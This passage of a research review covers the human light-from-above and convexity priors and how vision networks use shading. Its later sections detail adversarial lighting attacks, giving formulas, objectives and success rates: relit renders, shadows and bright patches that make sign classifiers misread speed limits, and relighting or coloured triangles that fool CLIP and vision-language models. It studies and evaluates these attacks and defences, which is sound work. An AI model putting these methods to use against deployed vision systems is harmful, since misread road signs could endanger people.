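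Real scenes are usually less ambiguous than this. In *Multistable Shape from Shading Emerges from Patch Diffusion*, Han, Zickler and Nishino (2024) point out that the mathematics assumes a perfectly matt surface of one colour under uniform light. Glossy highlights, cast shadows and repeated textures often reveal the true shape.

### Where people assume the light is

Researchers can find the lighting direction a person assumes by turning a shaded disk to different angles and asking whether it looks like a bump or a dent. They can also use visual search, in which a person looks for one odd item among many. According to *Lighting direction and visual field modulate perceived intensity of illumination*, people easily find an item lit from below among items lit from above, but the reverse search takes effort. Light from below seems unusual enough to stand out.

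Sun and Perona (1998), in *Where is the sun?*, found that the light direction people prefer is shifted to the left of overhead and strongly correlated with handedness. They saw the same preference in art spanning two thousand years. *Assumed Lighting Direction in the Interpretation of Cast Shadows* gives figures from several earlier experiments. In a visual-search experiment, shading gave the strongest impression of depth when the light was 23.3 degrees left of vertical for right-handed people and 7.9 degrees for left-handed people. In an experiment that rotated an ambiguous figure, the assumed direction was 26.1 degrees to the left.

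The sun is on the left no more often than on the right, so its position can't explain this shift. Culture may contribute, because another experiment found a leftward shift of about 30 degrees in people whose first language was English but only 8 degrees in those whose first language was Hebrew, which is written from right to left. Chimpanzees live under the same sun but seem to assume that light comes from the side. *The perception of shape from shading in a new light* reports that turning a vertically shaded figure by 90 degrees weakens the impression of depth in people but strengthens it in chimpanzees.

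People may also have more than one lighting prior. In *Distinct processes of lighting priors for lightness and 3-D shape perception*, Kobayashi, Zavagno and Morikawa (2021) gave the same participants one task about shape and another about how light or dark a surface looked. Participants assumed the light came from well to the left in the shape task, but from almost directly overhead in the lightness task.

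### Changing the prior by touch

A few hours of practice can shift the assumed direction of light. In *Experience can change the 'light-from-above' prior*, Adams, Graf and Ernst (2004) showed that active experience with a scene changes the prior, and that the change carries over to a different task.

Adams, Kerrigan and Graf (2010), in *Efficient Visual Recalibration from Either Visual or Haptic Feedback*, later studied how this learning works. Observers looked with one eye at four shaded disks and judged whether a marked one was a bump or a dent. Each observer made 192 judgements, eight at each of 24 angles, which gave the researchers a starting estimate of where that observer assumed the light came from.

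The researchers represented the light prior as a bell-shaped curve wrapped around a circle. It has a centre μ and a concentration κ, which is larger when the observer has a stronger preference for one direction:

p(φ) ∝ exp(κ cos(φ − μ))

A disk whose bright side points in direction θ is either a bump lit from θ or a dent lit from the opposite direction. If the two shapes are equally likely beforehand, dividing one probability by the other gives:

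odds of a bump = exp(2κ cos(θ − μ))

If κ is 1, a value invented for illustration, the odds are 7.4 to 1 for a bump when the disk's bright side points towards the assumed light. The odds are 1 to 1 when the bright side points 90 degrees away, and 7.4 to 1 for a dent when it points the opposite way. Adams and colleagues assumed that observers report each shape in proportion to its probability, so a disk with its bright side towards the assumed light would look like a bump on 88 percent of trials.

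During training, observers could feel the disks through a device that pushed back against a finger. The felt shapes were consistent with light coming from 30 degrees to one side of the direction the observer assumed, so some disks that looked like bumps felt like dents. On each training trial the observer explored all four disks, judged one of them by sight and then touched it.

From the first day, the 11 observers who received only touch feedback showed a significant shift in later tests by sight alone. Those who trained for a second day were still affected the following week, despite having returned to ordinary surroundings. Adams and colleagues suggest that the observers kept the new prior for the laboratory and the old one for everywhere else.

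Another 11 observers also saw each disk with both eyes throughout the training trials, which made its true shape visible from the start, and they learned much less. Ten more had no touch feedback and saw the true shape only at the moments when a finger would have touched the disk, but they learned about as much as the touch group. Learning seems to depend on first seeing the wrong shape and then having to correct it.

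*Modification of the convexity prior but not the light-from-above prior* found that touch training shifted the assumed direction of light when people judged shapes, but it found no such shift in visual search.

### A weak prior

People readily abandon the assumption of overhead light when a picture shows where the light really is. In *The human visual system's assumption that light comes from above is weak*, Morgenstern, Murray and Harris (2011) tested this assumption against conflicting lighting cues, such as shadows from an oblique light. People judged shape as if the light came from a direction between the assumed one and the one indicated by the cues, but the assumption had surprisingly little influence. Even cues that people could barely perceive could override it.

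Multiplying the bell-shaped curves can produce such a compromise. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the prior is centred overhead with a concentration of 1, and a shadow gives evidence for light from the right with a concentration of 3. The concentrations add like arrows, so the product is centred arctan(3/1), or about 72 degrees, to the right of overhead. Clear evidence can therefore move the estimate most of the way towards the direction it supports.

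Even a weak prior for overhead light can produce a strong crater illusion, because when nothing else in the picture shows where the light comes from, a slight preference can decide between two shapes that fit equally well. The illusion should therefore be most common in pictures with few other clues, such as close views of bare ground, and rarer in street scenes full of familiar objects and shadows.

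### The preference for bumps

People also tend to see bumps more readily than dents, a bias called the convexity prior. It shows up when light comes from the side, because the assumption of overhead light then favours neither shape. An article in Scientific American describes a disk shaded from left to right, which most people see as a ball lit from the left but can, with some effort, see as a hollow lit from the right. The article also demonstrates that people assume a single light source. When two rows of disks are shaded in opposite directions, seeing one row as balls makes the other look like hollows.

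If a person expects b bumps for every dent, the odds in the earlier formula become:

odds of a bump = b · exp(2κ cos(θ − μ))

With b = 4 and a weak lighting prior of κ = 0.5, the odds that a disk bright at the bottom is a bump are 4 × e⁻¹, or about 1.5 to 1. The preference for bumps then outweighs the lighting prior, and the disk is interpreted as a bump lit from below. In one experiment in *Directional Bias in the Perception of Cast Shadows*, the convexity prior also completely overrode the assumption of overhead light, and people mostly saw shaded disks as bumps wherever the disks' shadows fell.

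In the hollow-face illusion, the inside of a mask looks like an ordinary face bulging towards the viewer, even when the viewer knows it is hollow. As derived earlier, a hollow mask lit from above has the same shading as a normal face lit from below, so people who see a normal face must also misjudge the light's direction. Their experience of faces, which are never hollow, outweighs their expectation that light comes from above. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (Fukiage, 2026) cites a computer model that reproduces the illusion by inferring the 3D scene from an image.

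### Networks that estimate shape

Some networks output a 3D shape, for example as the depth or surface normal at each pixel, so their output must distinguish bumps from dents. In *Outdoor inverse rendering from a single image using multiview self-supervision*, Yu and Smith (2021) trained such a network on outdoor photographs. It estimates the surface normals, colours and shadows in a picture, and a further calculation finds the lighting that best fits them.

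Yu and Smith tested the network on the plates illusion, a picture of plates that people see as bulging or hollow depending on which way up it is. The plates actually bulge outwards. When the light in the picture ran vertically, the network's answers matched what people see. It reconstructed every plate as bulging when the picture was one way up and hollow when it was the other, and both times it estimated that the light came from above.

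When the picture is turned on its side, people switch between seeing the plates as bulging and as hollow. The network reconstructed some parts as bulging and others as hollow. The lighting calculation averaged the two interpretations and still put the light roughly overhead, although it came from the side.

The result shows that a network can make the same mistake as a person, but it is weak evidence that networks learn the prior on their own. The test used a single picture in four positions. Yu and Smith had also built a statistical model of natural outdoor lighting into their method, and the preference for overhead light may have come from that model.

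The network seems to have a weaker convexity prior than people do. Yu and Smith also used a photograph of a turbine blade with an S-shaped cross-section. People tend to see the blade as a cylinder, which would require different lighting from the rest of the scene, so the blade looks like a fake addition to the photograph. The network recovered the S shape, and Yu and Smith think this is partly because their method allows only one lighting condition for the whole picture.

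### One reading or two

Han and colleagues compared several shape models on pictures that could show either a bump or a dent. Wonder3D and Marigold, both derived from the image generator Stable Diffusion, tended to produce the shape that implied light from above. Depth Anything, a depth estimator trained on 62 million images, produced bumps for some of the pictures that the other two turned into dents.

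A picture of several bumps lit from below produced the same split. Wonder3D, Marigold and an older program called SIRFS interpreted the bumps as dents, and only Depth Anything got them right. Its correct answer doesn't show that it inferred the light's direction, because a model with a strong bias toward bumps would give the same answer and would fail on a dent lit from above.

The researchers also tried two satellite images of craters on Mars. Wonder3D, Marigold and Depth Anything each gave only one of the two possible shapes, a crater or a mountain. Two of the models can give different answers from run to run, but they still gave only one shape across 25 runs. A user would have no warning that the opposite shape fits the shading just as well.

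Han and colleagues built a small model that can produce both readings, bump and dent. It divides the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, generates a shape for each, and adjusts the shapes until they fit together. An optional step makes the lighting consistent across patches. The program estimates the lighting direction that best explains each patch's shading, then flips the shapes of patches whose direction differs from the majority's.

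One test picture contained four circles, with one shaded the opposite way from the other three. Each circle could be a bump or a dent, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations, but people who look at the whole picture see only two because they assume a single light. The model also produced two main answers when its lighting step was turned on. Without that step, each circle could switch between bump and dent independently of the others.

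Han and colleagues tested where the light-from-above prior comes from by training two models on the same shapes and changing only the lighting. The first model's training pictures were lit equally from above and below, while 80 percent of the second model's were lit from above. They ran each model 50 times on an ambiguous picture that looks like a dent if the light is overhead. The first model produced a balanced mixture of bumps and dents, and the second produced dents more often. Biased lighting in the training data was therefore enough to bias the answers.

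Han and colleagues produced a preference for bumps in a similar experiment. Their training patches were mostly convex, so they normally added flipped copies in which bumps became dents. Without these copies, the measured distance between the model's answers to the four-circle picture and an even mixture of the two correct shapes rose from 12.6 to 33.8, slightly worse than Wonder3D's 30.9.

### Generative models and inconsistent light

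An image generator learns what pictures usually look like, so it might also learn what lighting is normal. Fukiage tested this with 25 open image and video generators and 288 pairs of computer-rendered scenes. One scene in each pair was physically correct. In the other, Fukiage mirrored either the floor, which moved the shadows or reflections, or the central object left to right, so that its shading no longer matched its neighbours'.

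People rated how natural each picture looked on a five-point scale, with about 26 ratings per picture. For the generators, the program added noise to the picture and measured the model's error in the prediction it uses to remove that noise. This error, called the loss, tends to be lower for pictures that fit what the model has learned. Subtracting the loss for the correct scene from the loss for the altered one shows how much the alteration itself matters, since the two scenes share most of their content.

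The increases in loss partly followed the human ratings. Across the 288 pairs, the median correlation was 0.33, and the highest, from a version of the video model Wan2.1, was 0.64. People and models both responded strongly to a misplaced shadow under a teapot, whose handle and spout make its direction obvious, but only weakly to misplaced shadows under shapes without such landmarks. Reflections of the wrong colour bothered people much more than they affected the models.

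These generators evidently learned something about how light behaves within a scene. The experiment doesn't show that they have a prior for light from above, because the altered objects were mirrored left to right, and their shading was wrong only in relation to the rest of the picture. A better test would compare the loss for a scene lit consistently from below with the loss for the same scene lit from above. A higher loss for the scene lit from below would suggest such a prior.

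### What is known about classifiers

A classifier only has to give the right label, and for many objects it may be able to do that from outlines, colours and textures, without deciding whether each part of a surface is a bump or a dent. The results for shape models and generators therefore may not apply to classifiers.

The closest evidence comes from *Visual Search Asymmetry* (Gupta, Wu and colleagues, 2021), which builds a model of visual search around the ImageNet classifier VGG16. The model compares the network's features for a target with those for a larger picture, looks at the best match, and repeats this until it reaches the target. It had no training on search tasks.

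In one task, the target was a patch whose brightness changed in the opposite direction from the patches around it. People find this target faster when the brightness changes vertically than when it changes horizontally, and the model did too. The difference reversed when Gupta and colleagues trained the model on photographs turned by 90 degrees, so it came from the orientation of the training photographs.

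This shows that a classifier can be more sensitive to vertical than to horizontal shading. It doesn't show that the network has a bias toward light from above, since a bias toward light from below could produce the same result. The result could also come from other differences between the top and bottom of a photograph, such as a bright sky over darker ground, even if the network doesn't use shading to tell bumps from dents.

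A more direct test would use the other search asymmetry found in people, who notice an item lit from below more easily than one lit from above. Another test would train a small add-on module to tell bumps from dents in unambiguous pictures, using a classifier's features, and then apply it to ambiguous ones. If the module reliably labeled disks with bright tops as bumps and the same disks upside down as dents, that would suggest that the features carry a prior that light comes from above.

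Fukiage's experiment included 12 vision encoders, among them CLIP, DINOv2 and the ImageNet classifier ResNet-50. The encoders that agreed best with people overall missed a change in light direction on simple spheres that people noticed. This is weak evidence against a lighting prior, because the spheres had been mirrored left to right, a change that common data augmentation teaches networks to ignore. The encoders might respond differently to light from above or below.

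Networks can also use shading without depending much on the direction of the light. *From Images to 3D Shape Attributes* (2016) describes a network trained to predict properties of an object's 3D shape. In tests on synthetic images, the network relied more on shading than on outlines, but changes in lighting affected it relatively little.

A 2026 experiment suggests that recognition networks don't use shading the way people do. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, Nicholas Baker and colleagues made 120,000 pictures of 3D objects covered with the wrong textures, some with shading and some without. People were much better than every network at naming the objects by their shape. Shading and the shadows on an object's own surface helped people mainly when they saw the object from an unusual viewpoint, but helped the networks most at ordinary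 viewpoints.

Baker and colleagues argue that people use shading to work out an object's 3D structure, while networks treat it as a surface pattern, like texture. If they are right, a classifier may not represent bumps or dents at all, which would leave nothing for a light-from-above prior to influence. The classifier could still fail under light from below, because such light produces shading patterns that are rare in its training photographs.

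## Choosing the light to cause a mistake

An adversary who controls the light can make a scene brighter or dimmer, light it from another side, tint it, or throw a shadow across an object. Overall brightness seems to matter least. Alcorn and colleagues found that their three brightness settings made little difference to accuracy, and the models that Saxena and colleagues tested lost less than 2 points under strong darkening. The more harmful attacks change how light is spread over the object or the scene.

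### Following the loss to a harmful light

For *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, Liu, Tao and colleagues (2018) wrote a differentiable renderer, the kind of program that Alcorn and colleagues tried on poses, and used it to adjust the light step by step to raise a classifier's loss.

The shading formula in the previous section used a single lamp. Liu and colleagues instead describe the light from all directions, as if the object stood inside a large glowing sphere. Any pattern of light on the sphere is a weighted sum of standard patterns, the spherical harmonics, much as a sound is a sum of pure tones. The first pattern is equally bright everywhere, the next three are each brighter on one side than on the opposite side, and later ones have smaller patches. The researchers used 49 patterns, in bands numbered l = 0 to l = 6, with separate weights for red, green and blue, so 147 numbers describe the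 light.

For a matt surface that reflects a share ρ of the light and has the normal n, the formula in each colour is:

brightness = ρ Σ_l A_l Σ_m U_lm Y_lm(n)

Y_lm is pattern m in band l, and U_lm is its weight. A_l accounts for the way a matt surface blurs fine detail by adding up light from the whole half of the sphere it faces. The paper's formulas give A_l values of π, 2π/3, π/4, 0, −π/24, 0 and π/64 for l = 0 to 6. A pattern in the finest band therefore reaches the picture at a 64th of the strength of uniform light. Bands 3 and 5 have no effect, which leaves 31 useful weights per colour. The search can produce only smooth changes in shading, so it can't use the light to add pixel noise to the object.

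Brightness is a plain weighted sum of the U_lm, so its slope with respect to each weight is easy to calculate. The program combines that slope with the slope of the network's output and updates the light:

U ← U − γ · (∂C/∂I) · (∂I/∂U)

Here I is the picture, γ is the step size, and C is a loss that falls as the network becomes less confident in the correct label. The user can also define C to fall as the network becomes more confident in a chosen wrong label. An attack usually took a few seconds and fewer than ten steps.

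In one example, an ImageNet ResNet-101 gave the label "T-shirt" a probability of 86 percent under the original light. Under the adversarial light, that probability fell to 21 percent, and the top prediction became "miniskirt" at 28 percent. Random changes to the weights, within the same limit, fooled the classifier less often than the search did.

A light that fooled the network often still fooled it when the camera moved. Liu and colleagues took 500 views of an object that the network classified correctly, searched for a light using only some of them, and tested it on the rest. A light found from one view fooled the network on 29 percent of the unseen views, and a light found from five views fooled it on 64 percent. When they altered the object's shape instead, a change found from five views fooled the network on only 4 percent.

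The same lights also caused errors in networks that the search had not used, from 44 percent of pictures for DenseNet to 81 percent for AlexNet. Some of these are probably ordinary errors, because the test used only scenes that ResNet-101 recognised at the start, and the other networks may have misclassified some of those scenes under any light.

An adversary has fewer options when limited to realistic outdoor light. The researchers restricted the search to a daylight model with three settings, one for how hazy the sky is and two for the sun's position. Some skies still caused mistakes, but they were harder to find.

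This attack changes the direction, colour and brightness of the light together, so the results don't show which of these caused the mistakes. It doesn't change cast shadows, because the renderer doesn't account for objects that block the light. Liu and colleagues argue from examples that the pictures look more natural than those from pixel attacks of the same size, but they didn't ask people to label the pictures.

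### Errors inside the training range

Photographers rarely light a T-shirt with coloured light from several sides, which could explain why such light fools an ImageNet classifier. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, removed this possible explanation in their experiment by training networks on rendered scenes with a known range of lights and camera positions, then searching for errors within that range.

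The training set had about half a million pictures in 11 categories. Each category had 40 3D models, and each model appeared in 1,000 pictures. All the objects had the same plain material and the same background, so only shape could identify them. For each picture, the program drew the scene parameters evenly from these ranges:

| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
| Camera position | Any direction, 0.5 to 8 units from the centre |
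| Camera tilt | Any, including upside down |
| Field of view | 35 to 100 degrees |
| Number of lights | 1 to 4 |
| Position of each light | Any direction, 1 to 8 units from the centre |
| Height and width of each light | 0.1 to 5 units |
| Red, green and blue of each light | 0 to 1 each |

The camera takes 10 numbers and each light takes 11, including three for the point it faces, so a scene has between 21 and 54 parameters. Unlike the first renderer, this one produces the shadows an object casts on itself.

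The attack, CMA-Search, starts from a picture that the network classifies correctly. It draws a batch of similar lighting settings from a normal distribution around the starting point, renders them, and stops if the network misclassifies any. Otherwise it moves the distribution towards the settings where the network gave the correct category the lowest probability, and stretches it in the directions that lowered that probability. It stops after 15 rounds if it has found no mistake. The method needs no gradients. Gradient-based attacks had worked badly on scenes with so few parameters, and Engstrom and colleagues had the same problem with rotations and shifts.

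One version of the search varied only the camera, and another varied only the lights. The table gives each network's accuracy on random pictures of the training objects and the percentage of correctly classified pictures near which the search found an error. The last column gives the average change in the light as a percentage of the range.

| Network | Accuracy | Error found by moving the camera | Error found by changing the light | Change in light |
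|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 75 | 71 | 42 | 6.5 |
| ResNet18, pretrained | 76 | 58 | 36 | 5.4 |
| Anti-aliased network | 82 | 45 | 40 | 7.0 |
| Truly shift-invariant network | 80 | 53 | 25 | 6.7 |
| ViT | 58 | 85 | 65 | 4.6 |
| DeiT | 63 | 85 | 51 | 4.5 |
| DeiT, distilled | 64 | 86 | 55 | 4.5 |

The first four networks are convolutional and the last three are transformers. Changing the light caused errors less often than moving the camera, and required a larger change. Even so, if the accuracy in the table applies to the starting pictures, ResNet18 would classify about 44 percent of all pictures correctly after the light search, and ViT about 20 percent. The true worst-case accuracy may be lower. The rates are rough, because each comes from ten rounds of only 20 pictures.

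The transformers' apparent fragility is weak evidence that they are more sensitive to light itself, because they were also less accurate before any attack. A network that is wrong on 40 percent of random pictures will have more misclassified pictures close to the ones it gets right than a network that is wrong on 20 percent.

These errors are hard to explain by rare conditions alone, because the networks failed even within a training set that favoured no lighting direction or camera angle. Madan and colleagues also plotted the camera settings of the misclassified pictures and found no clear pattern. The networks did no worse on upside-down objects or odd viewpoints than on ordinary ones. This fits the idea of a default prior, because a network that has seen all orientations equally often should have no preference for upright. But a flat prior isn't enough to prevent errors, because the likelihood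 matters too.

However, a training set can sample conditions evenly and still contain too few examples. Even if each of the 21 parameters of a scene with one light could only be high or low, there would be 2²¹, or about two million, combinations, and the 1,000 pictures of an object would cover at most one in 2,000 of them. Some parameters, such as the size of the light, probably matter little, so the real coverage is better than this. Still, the networks had seen few examples close to any particular combination of light and camera. The experiment rules out a bias towards usual conditions as the cause of these errors, but not a lack of data.

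The networks also made many errors on random pictures to begin with. Madan and colleagues got a cleaner result with artificial data, where each example is a list of numbers. In one class every number lies between −10 and 10, and in the other between 20 and 40. Networks that classified more than 99 percent of new examples correctly still had errors near almost every example, unless the training set was very large. Going from 20 numbers per example to 100 raised the data needed for robustness almost a hundredfold. With 500 numbers, 10 million training examples were not enough.

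Madan and colleagues explain this geometrically. They argue that in many dimensions most examples lie close to a boundary between classes, and that a network trained on a finite sample places the boundary slightly wrong. That may describe what their networks learned, but the errors were avoidable. A rule that checks only whether the first number is above 15 classifies every possible example correctly, and the networks didn't learn it or anything as good. Chance also affected robustness. One network trained on 100,000 examples of 20 numbers each was robust. When the researchers retrained it from the same starting weights on new data, it had errors near only 8 percent of examples, compared with 99 percent when they kept the data and changed the starting weights.

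The researchers didn't test people on the rendered objects. It may be hard for a person to name a plain grey shape seen from a random angle under coloured lamps, and such a picture wouldn't count as adversarial. The researchers also found that ResNet18 and CLIP made errors on images close to real ImageNet photographs, but in those tests they changed only the viewpoint.

### Shadows and bright patches on traffic signs

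A shadow is easier to judge than a rendered lamp, because people read half-shaded road signs every day. In *Shadows can be Dangerous*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) looked for a triangular shadow that would make a network misread a sign.

They represent colours in the LAB system, which has one channel for lightness, L, and two for colour, A and B. In 400 photographs with shadows, lightness inside the shadow averaged 43 percent of lightness outside it, while the two colour channels kept 99 and 90 percent of their values. The simulated shadow therefore changes only lightness:

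L′ = kL inside the triangle, L′ = L outside it

The attack minimises the network's confidence in the right label, f_y, over the triangle's three corners, V:

min over V of f_y(S(x, V, k))

S(x, V, k) is the photograph x with the shadow added. The sign becomes darker only where the shadow falls, and the overall direction and colour of the light stay the same. The search needs only the network's outputs. It typically used around 100 queries per sign at the average shadow strength.

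The researchers attacked two small convolutional networks, one that classifies 16 kinds of US sign from the LISA dataset and one that classifies 43 kinds of German sign from the GTSRB dataset. Without shadows, both classified at least 99 percent of signs correctly. The table shows the percentage of signs the networks misclassified after the search.

| Lightness left in the shadow | US signs | German signs |
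|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100.0 | 97.4 |
| 43% (average shadow) | 98.2 | 90.5 |
| 70% | 72.7 | 66.7 |

Even a faint shadow that left 70 percent of the lightness caused the classifier to misclassify about two thirds of the German signs, though the search then needed more than twice as many queries. The researchers had excluded signs that were already dark or in shadow.

The effect carried over to real signs. Outdoors, a camera moved towards a US speed limit 25 sign while a shadow fell on the sign. The network misread the sign in all 220 frames of the video, and read it as 35 in 96 percent of them. Indoors, under artificial light, it misread each of four signs in between 95 and 100 percent of the frames. It usually gave the same wrong answer from frame to frame, so taking a vote over the frames wouldn't have helped.

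These physical tests are small. The outdoor result covers one sign, and the researchers marked its position in every frame by hand, whereas a car would have to find the sign itself. The attack also needs a single strong light, since several lamps wash out each other's shadows. When the researchers simulated the sun's movement, the errors on eight German signs lasted from dozens of seconds to several minutes. Zhong and colleagues did not ask anyone to read the shaded signs, but a plain shadow that leaves 43 percent of the lightness is unlikely to stop a person from reading a number.

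Extra light can have the same effect as a shadow. Hsiao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Light Can Also be Dangerous*, studied bright circular patches of the kind that sunlight, headlights or a reflection from a building can leave on a sign. Brightening one channel doesn't imitate this well, because strong light also changes how saturated the colours look and can cause glare. The researchers therefore trained a network, G, on pairs of pictures with and without the light, and used it to predict the change for each position of the patch:

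max over P of L(y, f(x + G(x, M_P)))

P is the circle's centre and radius, M_P marks the pixels inside it, f is the classifier, and L is the loss. The attack changes brightness and colour only inside the circle.

Hsiao and colleagues could use estimated gradients to find a light position that caused a mistake, restarting the search when it reached a flat region. Zhong and colleagues had tried a similar method on their triangular shadows and found the estimates unreliable, partly because each pixel is either inside the shadow or outside it.

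After 400 queries, the attack had the following success rates, in percent. Each set of signs had two networks, and "night" means the darker photographs in the dataset.

| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| German signs | 75.2 and 71.9 | 97.5 and 94.9 |
| US signs | 86.5 and 76.5 | 90.3 and 99.2 |

The attack worked better on dark photographs for all four networks, though the difference was small for one of the US networks. This may be because a bright patch stands out more on a dark sign. Hsiao and colleagues report that the attack also worked on every real sign they tried. They stress that such light can appear without an attacker, in which case a search for the worst position overstates the danger.

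### Relighting photographs for vision-language models

Sign classifiers are small networks that choose among a few dozen labels. In *When Lighting Deceives*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) instead tested vision-language models on ordinary photographs, changing the light over the whole scene with a method they named the Illumination Transformation Attack.

It places several soft lights in the picture. Light i has a centre (x_i, y_i), an intensity I_i and a radius r_i, and the total light at a point z is:

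F(z) = Σ_i I_i exp(−‖z − (x_i, y_i)‖² / (2r_i²))

Each light is brightest at its centre and fades smoothly with distance. The main experiments used three lights, described by 12 numbers in all, although in the researchers' comparison, two lights fooled the model most often. An image generator, IC-Light, then redraws the photograph to fit this pattern of light. The attack controls where the light falls and how strong it is, but not its colour. IC-Light may still alter colours and shadows when it redraws the scene.

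Two penalties are meant to keep the result realistic and the lights apart. With x for the photograph and x′ for the relit version, the search maximises:

−log p(y|x′) − 0.1 · D(x, x′) − 0.01 · Σ_{i<j} max(0, 50 − d_ij)

The first term grows as the model loses confidence in the right label. D measures how much the relighting changes the features that another trained network extracts from the picture. This measure matches human judgements of similarity better than pixel distance does. The last term penalises any two lights whose distance, d_ij, is below 50. The paper prints D and the last term with plus signs, but they can restrain the search only if they reduce the total. The search uses the same kind of evolutionary algorithm that Madan and colleagues used, with 20 candidates in each of up to 200 rounds.

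An attack from April 2026 is simpler. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, add one half-transparent coloured triangle to the picture. Nine numbers describe it: two for position, one for size, three for colour and three for the angles that fix its corners. The search minimises:

log(p(y|x′) + ε) − H

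ε is a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite. H is the entropy of the model's answer, so the search also favours uncertain answers. This attack changes colour and brightness within the triangle and leaves the direction of the light and the rest of the scene untouched.

Zhao and colleagues used the same 300 photographs, 80 candidate labels and four versions of CLIP as Hanqing Liu and colleagues. The table shows accuracy in percent. The rows for the shadow and the bright circle come from Hanqing Liu and colleagues, who applied the two traffic-sign attacks to these models.

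| | OpenCLIP | Meta-CLIP | EVA-CLIP | OpenAI CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 97 | 98 | 98 | 93 |
| Bright circle | 94 | 97 | 97 | 93 |
| Triangular shadow | 84 | 82 | 95 | 79 |
| Random relighting | 71 | 81 | 93 | 67 |
| Illumination Transformation Attack | 46 | 64 | 84 | 51 |
| Coloured triangle | 29 | 23 | 36 | 11 |

The shadow that fooled a sign classifier more than 90 percent of the time lowered these models' accuracy by 3 to 16 points, and the bright circle barely lowered it. The task may be part of the reason, since two speed-limit signs differ only in a digit or two, and a shadow can blur that difference more easily than it can make a couch look like something else. These models are also much larger than the sign classifier and were trained on far more varied pictures.

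Random relighting accounted for about half of the accuracy lost to the Illumination Transformation Attack on OpenCLIP and Meta-CLIP, and for more than half on OpenAI CLIP. The search for harmful light positions accounted for the rest. The loss from random relighting may still overstate the effect of light, because IC-Light generates a new version of the photograph, and any details it gets wrong can also lower accuracy. Relighting each photograph to match its original light would show how much accuracy is lost to these errors.

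The realism constraint only partly worked. The researchers had GPT-4o, not people, rate the pictures for naturalness on a four-point scale. Untouched photographs scored 3.65, randomly relit ones between 2.24 and 2.56, and the most harmful ones between 2.11 and 2.17. Nobody checked whether people would still label the attack's pictures correctly, so some of the errors may be on pictures that people would also find hard.

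### Is a coloured triangle a change of light?

By accuracy alone, the coloured triangle is a much stronger attack than relighting. OpenAI CLIP classified 11 percent of the photographs correctly with the triangle, compared with 51 percent with relighting. The triangle also covers no more than about 5 percent of a square picture, because the program draws it inside a circle whose radius is at most a fifth of the picture's shorter side.

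The two attacks break different assumptions, however. Relighting changes the shading of the whole scene, roughly as moving a lamp would. The triangle has sharp edges and a single colour, and it partly hides what lies behind it, so it is closer to a sticker than to a new lighting condition. If the program blends the triangle's colour with the picture, as the transparency setting suggests, a colour darker than the surface beneath can darken that surface, which a projected light can't do. Zhao and colleagues note that a larger triangle starts to look like something blocking the view. The high error rates may therefore reflect sensitivity to distracting objects as much as to light.

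The new search objective doesn't explain the difference. When Zhao and colleagues minimised only the probability of the correct label, accuracy was between 16 and 53 percent, lower than under the relighting attack on every model. They don't report results for a random triangle to compare with the random relighting, so we can't tell how much of the drop in accuracy comes from the search and how much any coloured triangle would cause.

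Both teams also gave the altered pictures to models that answer questions about images. GPT-4 graded the answers, and the table shows the percentage it marked correct for four of the six models.

| | Untouched | Random relighting | Illumination Transformation Attack | Coloured triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 68 | 59 | 48 | 24 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 64 | 50 | 43 | 26 |
| OpenFlamingo | 45 | 40 | 19 | 3 |
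| InstructBLIP | 68 | 57 | 44 | 15 |

The searches targeted only CLIP's labels, but the pictures also disrupted a different task. Each of these models uses an image encoder from the CLIP family, and the researchers chose the pictures to fool that encoder, so the results don't show that the effect carries over to an unrelated network. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about systems of late 2026.

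Zhao and colleagues also projected coloured triangles onto everyday objects and filmed them, and the models often failed on these images too. One described a bowl on a shelf as a coffee table with a built-in sink, and others identified a backpack as a vase. But the digital results did not reliably predict which models would fail more often with real light. OpenAI CLIP had been the most vulnerable on digital pictures and EVA-CLIP the least, yet in the physical tests EVA-CLIP was among the models that failed more often and OpenAI CLIP among those that failed less often. The physical tests used different objects and a narrower choice of colours, and either difference could have changed the order. Zhao and colleagues did not ask people to label the digital or the filmed pictures.

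### Training on difficult light

Neither of these studies tested a defence. The evidence that training helps comes from the experiments with traffic signs and the first renderer, and those covered much narrower tasks.

Zhong and colleagues retrained their sign classifiers with a random shadow on every training picture, because they considered full adversarial training too slow. The attack's success rate fell from 98 to 59 percent on US signs and from 90 to 74 percent on German signs, while accuracy on unshaded signs fell by less than 0.1 points. Successful searches also needed more queries, about 850 instead of 91 for the US signs. The retraining was useful, but an adversary could still find a harmful shadow for most signs. Hsiao and colleagues report that training on their adversarial pictures substantially lowered the success rate of the bright patches.

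A program could also try to remove shadows before the picture reaches the classifier, but that adds another network for an adversary to attack. The survey *Single-Image Shadow Removal Using Deep Learning* (2024) describes an attack on shadow-removal networks that makes larger changes in the lit parts of a picture and keeps those in the shaded parts hard to notice.

*Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* compared training with random lighting to training with adversarial lighting. The researchers trained one network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and two more on CIFAR-100 plus 100 rendered pictures of oranges. For one of these two, the light on the oranges varied at random, and for the other, the program kept searching during training for light that fooled the network. For the test, they took 500 photographs of real oranges under patterns of light from a projector.

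| Training | Accuracy on the orange photographs (%) |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 only | 4.6 |
| With 100 oranges in random light | 40.4 |
| With 100 oranges in adversarial light | 65.8 |

All three versions scored about 77 percent on CIFAR-100's own test pictures, so the extra training did not reduce accuracy on them. Training with adversarial light beat training with random light by 25 points, which agrees with the results for rotations and viewpoints, where training on changes found by a search also beat training on random ones.

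The jump from 4.6 to 40.4 percent is harder to interpret. The second network's training added both extra pictures of oranges and varied light, and no network was trained on extra oranges in ordinary light to separate the two effects. Every test photograph showed an orange, so a network that had become more likely to answer "orange" for any picture would also have scored higher. A test with several kinds of fruit would show whether this had happened.

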